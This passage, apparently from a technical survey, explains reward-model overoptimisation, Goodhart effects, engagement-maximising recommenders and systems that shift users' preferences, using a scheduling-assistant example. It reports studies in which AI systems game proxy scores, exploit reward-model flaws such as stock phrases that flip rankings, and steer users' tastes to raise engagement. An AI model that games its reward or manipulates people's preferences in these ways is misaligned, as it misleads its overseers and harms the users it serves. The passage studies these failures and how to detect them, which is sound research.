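Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowledge of irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of values, however powerful the system is. The simulation supports this only for the learning period. All the view-maximising systems drifted towards the same −2.4, so hiding a user's weaknesses from such a system delays the harm but doesn't prevent it. Marta's developers can leave out data on how easily she gives in, but if giving in raises her rating, the model will learn this from the ratings anyway. The size of the harm depends on choices the researchers made, including the factor of 100 and the assumption that tricks are worth nothing to users.

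### Whether preferences are the right target at all

Even if a system inferred Marta's preferences correctly, satisfying them might be the wrong goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use "preferentist", a term borrowed from the philosophy of welfare, for four theses that most alignment research partly assumes.

The descriptive thesis is that people act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function, which gives each outcome a single number for how much they prefer it. Besides the systematic mistakes, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people can't always rank their options. Someone choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom may prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good, which a single number for each option can't represent. Preferences also come from reasons, which a number leaves out. If Marta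 rates her week a 9, the developers don't learn whether it was restful or productive, so they have little basis for predicting how she would like a kind of week she has never had.

Another thesis is that a rational agent, human or artificial, should maximise expected utility. The classic argument is that an agent that doesn't can be led through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. More importantly for Marta, expected utility theory describes how to pursue preferences but not which preferences are worth having.

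The remaining theses define alignment with one user as satisfying that user's preferences, and alignment with many users as satisfying their preferences added together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against the first definition that a user's preferences change over time and differ between contexts, so "her preferences" does not identify a single target. They argue against the second that users' answers may not measure what the developer wants to add up. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether the model should write them, and copyright holders might reasonably have a veto.

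Some critics of using preferences in place of values propose aligning each system with standards for its role, negotiated by the people affected. A good assistant, for instance, would leave hard choices to the user and respect the values behind a request. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism and traces the habit of substituting preferences for values to revealed preference theory in economics.

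The best defence of using preferences is that they leave the decision with the person concerned. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) acknowledges that relying on preferences protects pluralism, because economists then avoid judging what a good life is, although choices also reflect power and what people have got used to. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that learning each user's own preferences respects their autonomy, whereas averaging imposes the norms of the majority. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when a system may resist what a user says they want for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing. Any alternative to preferences has to answer both questions. For example, an assistant that refused to let Marta postpone anything would be acting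 on its developers' idea of a good life.

There is also a practical case for relying on people's choices. In an online experiment with real incentives, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI agents that made decisions for people based on either their past choices or their written instructions. Past choices worked better overall, largely because people struggled to put their preferences into words, though the difference varied a lot between participants.

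Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still accept preferences as a target for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another. They also accept preferences as evidence about standards. Developers who adopt their proposal would still have to interpret people's answers about what a good assistant does. An assistant could reasonably use Marta's ratings to choose between a morning and an afternoon dentist appointment, but not to decide whether she files her taxes.

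### Engagement against stated preferences

People's choices on real platforms also differ from what they say they want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replies, retweets and time spent on a tweet. Users then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each tweet.

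Overall, users rated the tweets the algorithm selected slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so a developer who looked only at behaviour would have judged it a success for political tweets too.

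In an exploratory analysis, the researchers re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by the user's stated preferences. This reduced anger and partisanship, mostly by removing tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Stated preferences therefore have their own bias, although the pool was small and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of it, which left users little civil disagreement to choose from.

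*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured users' values instead of their reactions to single posts. In the study, 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and a language model labelled the values expressed in posts from the accounts they followed. Users' values correlated positively with the values in those posts (0.302) but negatively with the values that the algorithm amplified (−0.150). In a replication, the correlation with amplified values was still negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

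Differences between kinds of engagement may explain this. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to argue, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. A system that treats replies as approval will therefore show people more of what annoys them. The evidence for this mechanism is thin, since it comes from 961 engagements by 149 people and no experiment has tested the mechanism. But it shows that different kinds of behaviour measure different things, and that developers make a normative assumption when they decide how much each action counts.

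### Predicted brain responses

A developer might hope to predict people's brain activity instead of relying on their choices or answers. Meta's TRIBE, which won a 2025 competition for predicting brain activity, uses a video's images, sound and speech to predict the response across the surface of the brain, second by second. Its training data came from brain scans of more than 700 people. If predicted brain activity measured how engaging a moment is, developers could measure engagement without scanning or surveying viewers.

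Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, compared the overall strength of TRIBE's predicted brain response in each second with YouTube's record of which moments viewers replay most. They used the first minute of 48 videos. Viewers replay openings a lot whatever they contain, so they removed the general trend over time from both series. The remaining correlation averaged 0.058 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.15). The loudness of the soundtrack did about as well, at 0.040. The replay data were reliable enough for a perfect predictor to reach a correlation of about 0.9.

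The researchers also trained a model to predict replays from TRIBE's full output, but it learned only the typical shape of a replay curve and nothing about the particular video. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.47 on videos it had not seen, the same as using the average replay curve of the other videos with no brain prediction. After a stricter correction for time, its predictions matched the correct video (0.14) no better than unrelated ones (0.15).

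This result covers only one model and one kind of behaviour. The data rule out correlations above about 0.14 but not a small real effect. TRIBE's output also leaves out the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain whose measured activity has predicted which crowdfunding projects succeed. Still, a model can predict the average person's brain response very well without being any use for predicting what viewers do next. Even a strong correlation would only have linked brain activity to replays, and replays, like replies, may not benefit anyone.

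### Checks before anyone relies on the rating

Marta's developers should first write down the assumptions under which a higher rating means a better week. One possible assumption is that, apart from random error, she gives higher ratings to weeks that better serve her goals. No amount of rating data can confirm this, so someone has to take responsibility for assuming it.

They can then find out where the assumption matters by fitting the same data under different assumptions, for example that people make only random errors, or that they tend to give less weight to later costs. If every assumption puts the dentist's appointment on Thursday, the assistant can suggest Thursday. If some put the tax return tonight and others put it next week, the data don't determine which is right, and the assistant should show Marta both plans, along with the date and size of the fine.

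As well as counting missed deadlines, the developers could pick highly rated weeks at random and ask users six weeks later whether, knowing how things turned out, they would want more weeks like that. If users regret one in twenty such weeks, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one regretted week. Estimating the rate, or comparing kinds of week, takes a sample several times as large. The comparison is worth the extra sampling because a single average can hide a group of bad cases, as it would have hidden the political tweets on Twitter.

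To check that the model has learned something about Marta in particular, they can compare its forecasts for her with her average rating, and then with other users' ratings from the same weeks. If the forecasts fit other users as well as they fit her, the model may have learned only patterns that users share, such as higher ratings in weeks with a public holiday.

Finally, the developers can look at which details of a plan raise the forecast. Marta values a free evening with her daughter. If an entertaining suggestion late on Sunday, just before the rating, raises the forecast just as much, the model has learned one of her weaknesses. The developers can stop the assistant from timing suggestions that way, but they will have to repeat the check, because the model can learn other weaknesses from new ratings. Because of Goodhart's law, they should also repeat all these checks once the assistant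 starts maximising the rating.

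## Estimating how far the score can be pushed before it misleads

The assistant's developers can use checks on ordinary weeks to measure how wrong the rating model is about ordinary suggestions. Once the assistant keeps only the highest-scoring suggestions, it favours both those Marta would like and those the model overrates. To estimate how much of a high score reflects what Marta would like, we assume for now that the assistant's actions don't change what she wants.

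### How selection picks out errors

The score is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is a suggestion's value to Marta and $X$ is the model's error. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), a suggestion's expected value to Marta is half its score. For example, if the developers know only that $U = 3$, value and error are equally likely explanations, so each contributes 1.5 on average.

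The score has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest-scoring of 100 suggestions has a score of about $2.51 \times 1.41 = 3.5$ and an actual value of about 1.8. Marta still gets a much better suggestion than a random one, but the improvement is only half what the score predicts.

If value and error have variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$, then

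$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\,u.$$

In the earlier example of fifty equally good suggestions, $\sigma_V = 0$, so the whole gain is error. If $\sigma_V = 1$ and the developers halve the standard deviation of the error to 0.5, the real share of the gain rises to 80%. The best of 100 then scores 2.8 and has a real value of 2.2, which is a lower score but a higher real value than with the larger error.

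A model whose score is equal parts value and error would rank 75% of random pairs correctly, and halving the error would raise this to 85%. Real models are in this range. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, trained ten language models on a public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure on which guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Adding information such as the answer's length and toxicity raised the best result to 0.84. The comparison is loose, partly because some of the disagreement between the models and the human choices comes from inconsistent raters.

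If the errors are independent and normally distributed, choosing the top-scoring suggestion from a larger set always improves the true value on average, but by less and less. The top-scoring suggestion out of 10,000 has an average score of 5.4 and an average true value of 2.7. More selection can lower the true value only if the errors follow some other pattern or the score leaves something out.

### Rare, large errors

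A standard normal error exceeds 5 only about once in 3.5 million draws. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are much more common, because the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. The table compares normal errors with errors from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example. Value is normally distributed in both cases.

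| Score of the chosen suggestion | Expected value, normal errors | Expected value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

With normal errors, a score of 10 most likely combines a value near 5 with an error near 5. When errors are heavy-tailed, an error near 10 is far more likely than an exceptional value, so a very high score is mainly evidence of a very large error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of a suggestion returns to the average as the required score rises, which leaves Marta no better off than if she had not searched.

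The usual safeguard, a penalty on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, may not prevent this. Suppose that errors above $t$ occur with probability $1/t^3$. A policy that produces an error above 100 in 1 of every 100 answers raises its average score by more than 1, at a divergence of only about 0.08 nats (units of KL divergence based on natural logarithms). Producing an error above 10,000 in 1 of every 10,000 answers raises the average just as much, at a divergence of about 0.002 nats. By comparison, shifting a standard normal score up by 1 requires a divergence of 0.5 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that when scores are heavy-tailed, for any average score and any divergence above zero, some policy achieves that average at that divergence.

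The proof doesn't show that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary penalised training increases both the score and the divergence. They also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores that the larger one, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 answers from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, but its scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for text that Starling would score too highly. A policy that used the best example 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average score for 13 nats of divergence, so exploiting it would not have been worthwhile.

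But light tails are enough only if the errors are independent of value. In one of their counterexamples, value is standard normal, and the errors are normal with a variance of 4 when value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The model is right on average at every level of value, and none of its errors are heavy-tailed. Yet as the required score rises, the expected value of the chosen answer falls to 0, because only mediocre answers have errors large enough to reach that score. Marta's ten-point scale limits the size of her model's errors, but the model could still behave like this if it predicted her best and worst weeks well and was unreliable about the ones in between.

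### Objectives that leave something out

A score can be perfectly accurate about what it measures and still omit something that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a case where a person values several attributes of the world but a system's objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for limited resources.

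Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The system's objective counts only revenue and engagement quality. With invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute, optimisation could go as follows.

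| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| Best balance | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Full optimisation | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective improves throughout, while total utility first rises and then falls below its starting level. This is worse than the effect of independent heavy-tailed error, which only wastes the search.

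Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under certain conditions, optimising any fixed objective that omits an attribute eventually makes the person worse off, with no limit to the harm. The system must keep optimising until its score is as close as possible to the highest achievable. Changing the world too far in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, as tends to happen when each attribute brings diminishing returns or becomes harder to increase. An omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough, because a floor, such as the one on Marta's hours of sleep, limits the damage.

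The theorem describes optimisation run to its end, and a small amount of optimisation can still be safe. If the objective includes the attributes that currently give the person the most utility per unit of resource, and the system reduces other attributes only when this helps its objective, then close to the starting point every improvement in the objective also raises the person's utility. As the levels of the attributes change, different attributes come to give the most utility per unit of resource, and the guarantee no longer holds unless somebody updates the objective.

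Rewards that a program can verify avoid many of the errors of a learned model, but they can still leave out things that matter. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, give the example of rewarding an image generator for text that a program can read correctly, which ignores the quality of the rest of the image. A learned score for the whole image covers more, but Han and colleagues warn that the generator can then drift away from realistic images during training without anyone noticing, because the results still look acceptable. The developers of Marta's assistant could reward it for tax returns filed on time, which is easy to verify, but it might then fill all her free evenings with paperwork.

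### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall of true quality in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

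The researchers tried reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For both, they measured optimisation pressure by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy.

For best-of-$n$, the divergence depends only on $n$. Let $u$ be the share of ordinary answers that score below a given answer. For the winner of $n$ candidates, $u$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, compared with 1 for an ordinary answer. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ over winners. Since the average of $\log u$ over winners is $-1/n$,

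$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

If Marta's assistant picks the best of fifty suggestions, the divergence is 2.9 nats and $d$ is 1.7.

The gold score followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast quality improves at first and $\beta$ is how strongly the errors counteract this improvement. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed it with $n$ up to 60,000.

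The best-of-$n$ peak is where the derivative $\alpha - 2\beta d$ equals zero, at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Solving the KL formula for $n$ gives about 1,400 candidates.

| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
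| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.6 | 1.02 |

The gain is nearly flat around its peak. With a hundred candidates, it is already 94% of the best possible, so a developer who is unsure where the peak is loses little by stopping early.

For reinforcement learning, the derivative is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at $d = 2.7$, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. With $\beta = 0.4$, it is at $d = 4.5$, or 20 nats. Because $\alpha/\beta$ is in the exponent, a small error in estimating $\beta$ causes a large error in the predicted peak.

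If independent normal error were the only problem, the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always have been better in that data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length even when more length no longer helps. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. Enlarging the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters barely changed where the gold score peaked.

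The experiment also shows that KL divergence is a limited measure of optimisation pressure. Reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. A policy can diverge a long way by changing its wording in ways that don't affect the score, while a small, well-aimed change can matter a lot. A limit of 6 nats found with best-of-$n$ therefore doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence and mostly had the same effect as stopping earlier, though the researchers suspected that this depended on their training settings.

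The gold model was itself a reward model, so the curves leave out any mismatch between raters' choices and what people want. The researchers also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could.

### What later work has changed

More recent experiments have found the same rise and fall without an artificial gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used best-of-$n$ on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems with known answers. A small Llama model wrote the solutions and a reward model chose among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. On harder reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Two newer reward models of comparable size did worse on GSM8K than the older one, so a newer model isn't automatically safer to optimise. These models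 are all small, and the results don't show how the largest reward models would perform.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways quality can change as best-of-$n$ uses more candidates: it can keep improving, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. The paper presents a theorem that quality changes direction at most once as the number of candidates grows. This holds if quality also changes direction at most once as the score increases, but it can't hold in every case, because quality that repeatedly rose and fell as the score increased could produce several turns. Developers who assume this condition is met can stop searching once they have clearly seen quality fall.

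Direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which use no separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score.

The 2022 experiment left open how much optimisation a given amount of data supports. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an answer from a simplified model in which the values of different answers are independent and normal. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence allowed, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of value and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request, the gain is at most about

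$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, the data contain no more information that the search can use. With 10,000 comparisons and $p = 0.01$, the upper limit is 4.6 nats, which a best-of-$n$ search reaches with about 270 candidates. A real model may reach its peak earlier.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gain depends on $M$, the number of comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 candidates per request. As they increased $M$ from 600 to 300,000, the gain closely followed the square root of $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for logarithmic growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. According to the formula with $p = 1$, 500 times as much data raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%, and doubling the data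 again adds less than 3%. They have not yet tested this with human judgements or reinforcement learning.

New data from the optimised policy can help more than extra data of the original kind, because they cover the answers the policy now gives. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of training, updating the reward model each time. Overoptimisation decreased over the first three or so rounds, then levelled off without disappearing.

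Reward models also remain sensitive to details unrelated to an answer's quality. Besides its synonym experiments, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a simpler test in which the researchers added stock phrases to answers. For a question about when the Declaration of Independence was signed, a reward model preferred the correct answer, 2 August 1776, to 4 July. It reversed its ranking when the correct answer ended with a warning that it might be misleading and the wrong one ended with an assurance that it was helpful and safe. The researchers argue that larger models can have this weakness too.

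An assistant that drafts the same suggestion in fifty wordings can therefore gain a higher score without offering Marta a better plan. The assistant's developers can estimate how much this matters by scoring several rewordings of each suggestion. If wording accounts for 30% of the variance in scores, and Marta doesn't care about wording, then in the simple normal model at least 30% of the gain from selection is error. The share may be higher, because rewording doesn't reveal errors shared by all versions of a suggestion.

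### When a more accurate model helps

Greater accuracy helps when it reduces the errors that inflate the scores of the selected answers, as halving the random error did for the best of 100 suggestions. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that the best reward model for best-of-$n$ is always one that ranks every answer correctly.

But average accuracy barely reflects rare errors. Suppose that one suggestion in 1,000 contains a phrase that the model hugely overrates. Such suggestions appear in only 0.2% of random pairs, so removing the flaw would improve measured accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. Yet the highest-scoring of 50 suggestions would contain the phrase 5% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 would contain it 63% of the time. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual reward models for robots, reports a real case in which good overall results hid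 errors in the cases that optimisation made more common. Developers should therefore measure accuracy on the selected suggestions as well as on a random sample.

Reinforcement learning depends on how far apart the scores are, as well as on whether they rank plans correctly. A model that ranks every plan correctly but gives them all scores between 7.00 and 7.01 provides a very weak training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that such a model can improve a policy much more slowly than a less accurate one whose scores differ more. This result concerns training speed, and accurate models are still usually harder to exploit.

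If the ratings omit something, such as the fine for late filing, predicting them more accurately could even make things worse by helping the assistant find the plans that raise the rating most while sacrificing everything else.

### Noticing the peak without a gold score

Outside an experiment there is no gold score, and the predicted rating can keep rising long after true value has begun to fall. Training statistics aren't a reliable substitute. *EvalStop* (2026) compared rules for detecting training runs that were exploiting their reward. Stopping when the training loss levelled off caught 38.3% of these runs and interrupted 24.7% of healthy ones. When a rule that used a separate evaluation stopped a run, it was right 98.3% of the time, and it interrupted 1.5% of healthy runs.

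For Marta's assistant, the most direct evaluation is a trial with new ratings. The developers could randomly assign users to receive the best of 1, 10, 50 or 250 suggestions, and compare the ratings they report on Sunday. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the developers need about 900 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference between two groups. Because the curve is flat near its peak, the trial may not find the exact best number. If the 50 and 250 groups report similar ratings, the developers have no reason to use 250.

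Developers can also use the trial to spot a problem before ratings fall. For each group, they can divide the actual gain over a single random suggestion by the predicted gain. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, this ratio stays constant however hard the assistant selects, so a falling ratio is a sign of some other kind of error. If the best-of-$n$ curve from 2022 applies and the predicted score grows in proportion to $d$, the ratio when ratings peak is half its value under light selection. This is a rule of thumb, because the predicted scores in that experiment were only roughly proportional to $d$.

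Between trials, a second reward model not used in the selection can score the chosen suggestions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the two models' scores as a measure of overoptimisation. The second model should be trained on different raters' judgements and start from a different base model, because models with the same flaws will overrate the same bad suggestions. A growing gap is therefore stronger evidence of overoptimisation than a small gap is of its absence.

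Developers can also check, without new ratings, whether the winning suggestions have become unusual. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When its predictions were poor, the answer was probably unusual and the reward less trustworthy. On GSM8K with 512 candidates, choosing the most typical answer by this measure alone gave 80.3% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the reward model. Unusual suggestions can be good or bad, so they call for a closer look rather than automatic rejection.

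Reading the winning answers sometimes reveals the problem. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Marta's developers could compare a hundred winning suggestions with a hundred random ones and look for anything more common among the winners, such as flattery, shorter to-do lists or tasks moved to the following week.

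All of these methods test for errors in predicting the rating. To detect what the rating leaves out, the developers need to compare missed deadlines and regret after six weeks across the same groups. Either may start to rise while Sunday ratings are still improving, and the useful limit on selection is then the point where that rise begins.

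## Checking whether the system can change the preferences it is scored on

The estimates of how far a score can be pushed assumed that Marta wants the same things whatever the assistant does. If the assistant can change what she wants, it can go wrong even when its forecasts are perfect. Suppose in January Marta gives a 6 to a week in which she finishes only half her tasks. After the assistant spends three months giving her short to-do lists and sending cheerful messages about taking it easy, she gives the same kind of week an 8. The model predicts the 8 correctly, so comparing its forecasts with her ratings would show no error.

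This change in her preferences may be good or bad for her. She may have become less hard on herself, or she may have stopped expecting much help. Developers can more easily find out whether their objective rewards such changes than whether the changes are good for her. An objective has an influence incentive if the system scores highest by changing the person's preferences.

### Recommenders that change their audience

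The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in 2019 that a system optimised to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) builds on this argument. Some tastes are easier to satisfy because more content exists for them, or because people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. A system can learn to shift people's tastes without a plan to manipulate them, because trial and error can find sequences of recommendations that lead to higher scores later.

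*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that the problem affects even a system that only predicts clicks. Such a system can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users more predictable, and the accuracy figure is the same either way. Whether it learns to make users more predictable depends on the training method. Ordinary training corrects each prediction separately and never connects a recommendation with its later effect on users, so the incentive exists but the system doesn't learn to act on it.

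Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site to see what would reveal a system's ability to change the preferences it is scored on. A small neural network chose the top article. Showing an article to one type of user increased that type's interest in the topic, and users with little interest in the top article visited less often. They compared ordinary training with population-based training, which ran 20 learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth.

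Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when accuracy was lower. The researchers built drifting interests into the simulation, so their finding is that changing the training method increased the drift, even though performance was measured in the same way.

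*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) shows how a recommender could learn to change its users' preferences. Evans and Kasirzadeh show this using causal influence diagrams, which map how a system's actions affect the user and the reward. In their simulation, the standard Q-learning algorithm learned to make recommendations that shifted simulated users' tastes. They also argue that remedies for similar kinds of tampering would not work for user tampering.

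Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured what such a shift costs users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their simulated users had tastes that could move around a circle. In two regions of the circle, users chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. Users also drifted towards tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. One recommender maximised engagement with its next recommendation (myopic), and another maximised total engagement over the whole interaction (long-horizon). The researchers then scored the content that users chose by three different sets of tastes:

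| Tastes used for scoring | Myopic recommender | Long-horizon recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Those users had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| Those they would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender achieved 31% more engagement, mainly by gathering users in one region of the circle. Judged by users' original tastes, their eventual choices had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. The researchers chose the setting so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, so these figures show that the effect is possible but don't measure its size on a real platform.

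They also tested whether developers could predict the shift before release. They trained a model on simulated users' past choices under other recommenders, then used it to predict how tastes would change under a new one. The model correctly ranked the long-horizon recommender below a version penalised for shifting preferences. But it predicted that the unpenalised recommender would score 1.28 when judged by users' original tastes, and the actual score was −0.08. Developers can use such forecasts to choose between designs, but a high predicted score doesn't show that a design is safe.

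### Evidence from real users

Experiments have shown that content can change people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues cite studies in which recommendations or changes to a feed affected people's behaviour, mood, beliefs or preferences. Krueger and colleagues cite one in which seeing a fake news story made people judge it more accurate. These studies don't show that a deployed system has learned to raise its score by changing its users.

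There is less evidence for that stronger claim. In 2022, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much unwanted or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues still considered it an open question whether real long-horizon recommenders discover harmful strategies. They cited clickbait and chatbot flattery as documented behaviour that fits the theory. Both can raise a score without lasting change in what people want, so they are only indirect evidence of preference shifts.

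The studies of Twitter and X users described earlier don't answer the question either, because they didn't track how users' preferences changed. A direct test would measure the same people's preferences before and after months of use, compare them with similar people who didn't use the system, and check whether any change raised the system's score.

### A model in which preferences can change

Researchers usually describe a system that acts over time as a Markov decision process. The process consists of a set of situations $S$, a set of actions $A$, a rule $T$ for how likely each action is to lead to each new situation, and a single reward function $R$ that scores each step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of $H$ steps. Using a single reward function implies that the person's preferences never change.

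The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues drops this assumption. It defines a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process as

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta \in \Theta} \rangle.$$

Each $\theta$ is a cognitive state, meaning everything about a person that affects how they evaluate an action, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The transition rule becomes

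$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

so an action can change both the situation and the person. For Marta, $s$ is her calendar and unfinished tasks, $a$ is a suggestion, and $\theta$ is how she judges a week.

Developers can score any step using the preferences a person has in any cognitive state, even if she was in a different state when the step was taken. Marta in January has views about how the assistant should treat her in April, and vice versa. Developers therefore have to decide which Marta's preferences to use for each step before they add up a total score. If one policy is best according to her preferences in every possible state, it is the natural choice, although under some ways of adding up the scores another policy would still come out ahead. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the setting normatively ambiguous.

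Developers who make the cognitive state part of the situation and keep a single reward function must still specify how that function scores an action that one version of Marta likes and another dislikes. The most natural reading is that Marta's current preferences determine the score, but this is only one of several possible answers.

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare a policy $\pi$ with an inaction policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system always does nothing. People change without the system too, and the inaction policy gives each possible sequence of cognitive states $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \ldots, \theta_{H-1})$ a certain probability. A policy influences the person if it changes these probabilities:

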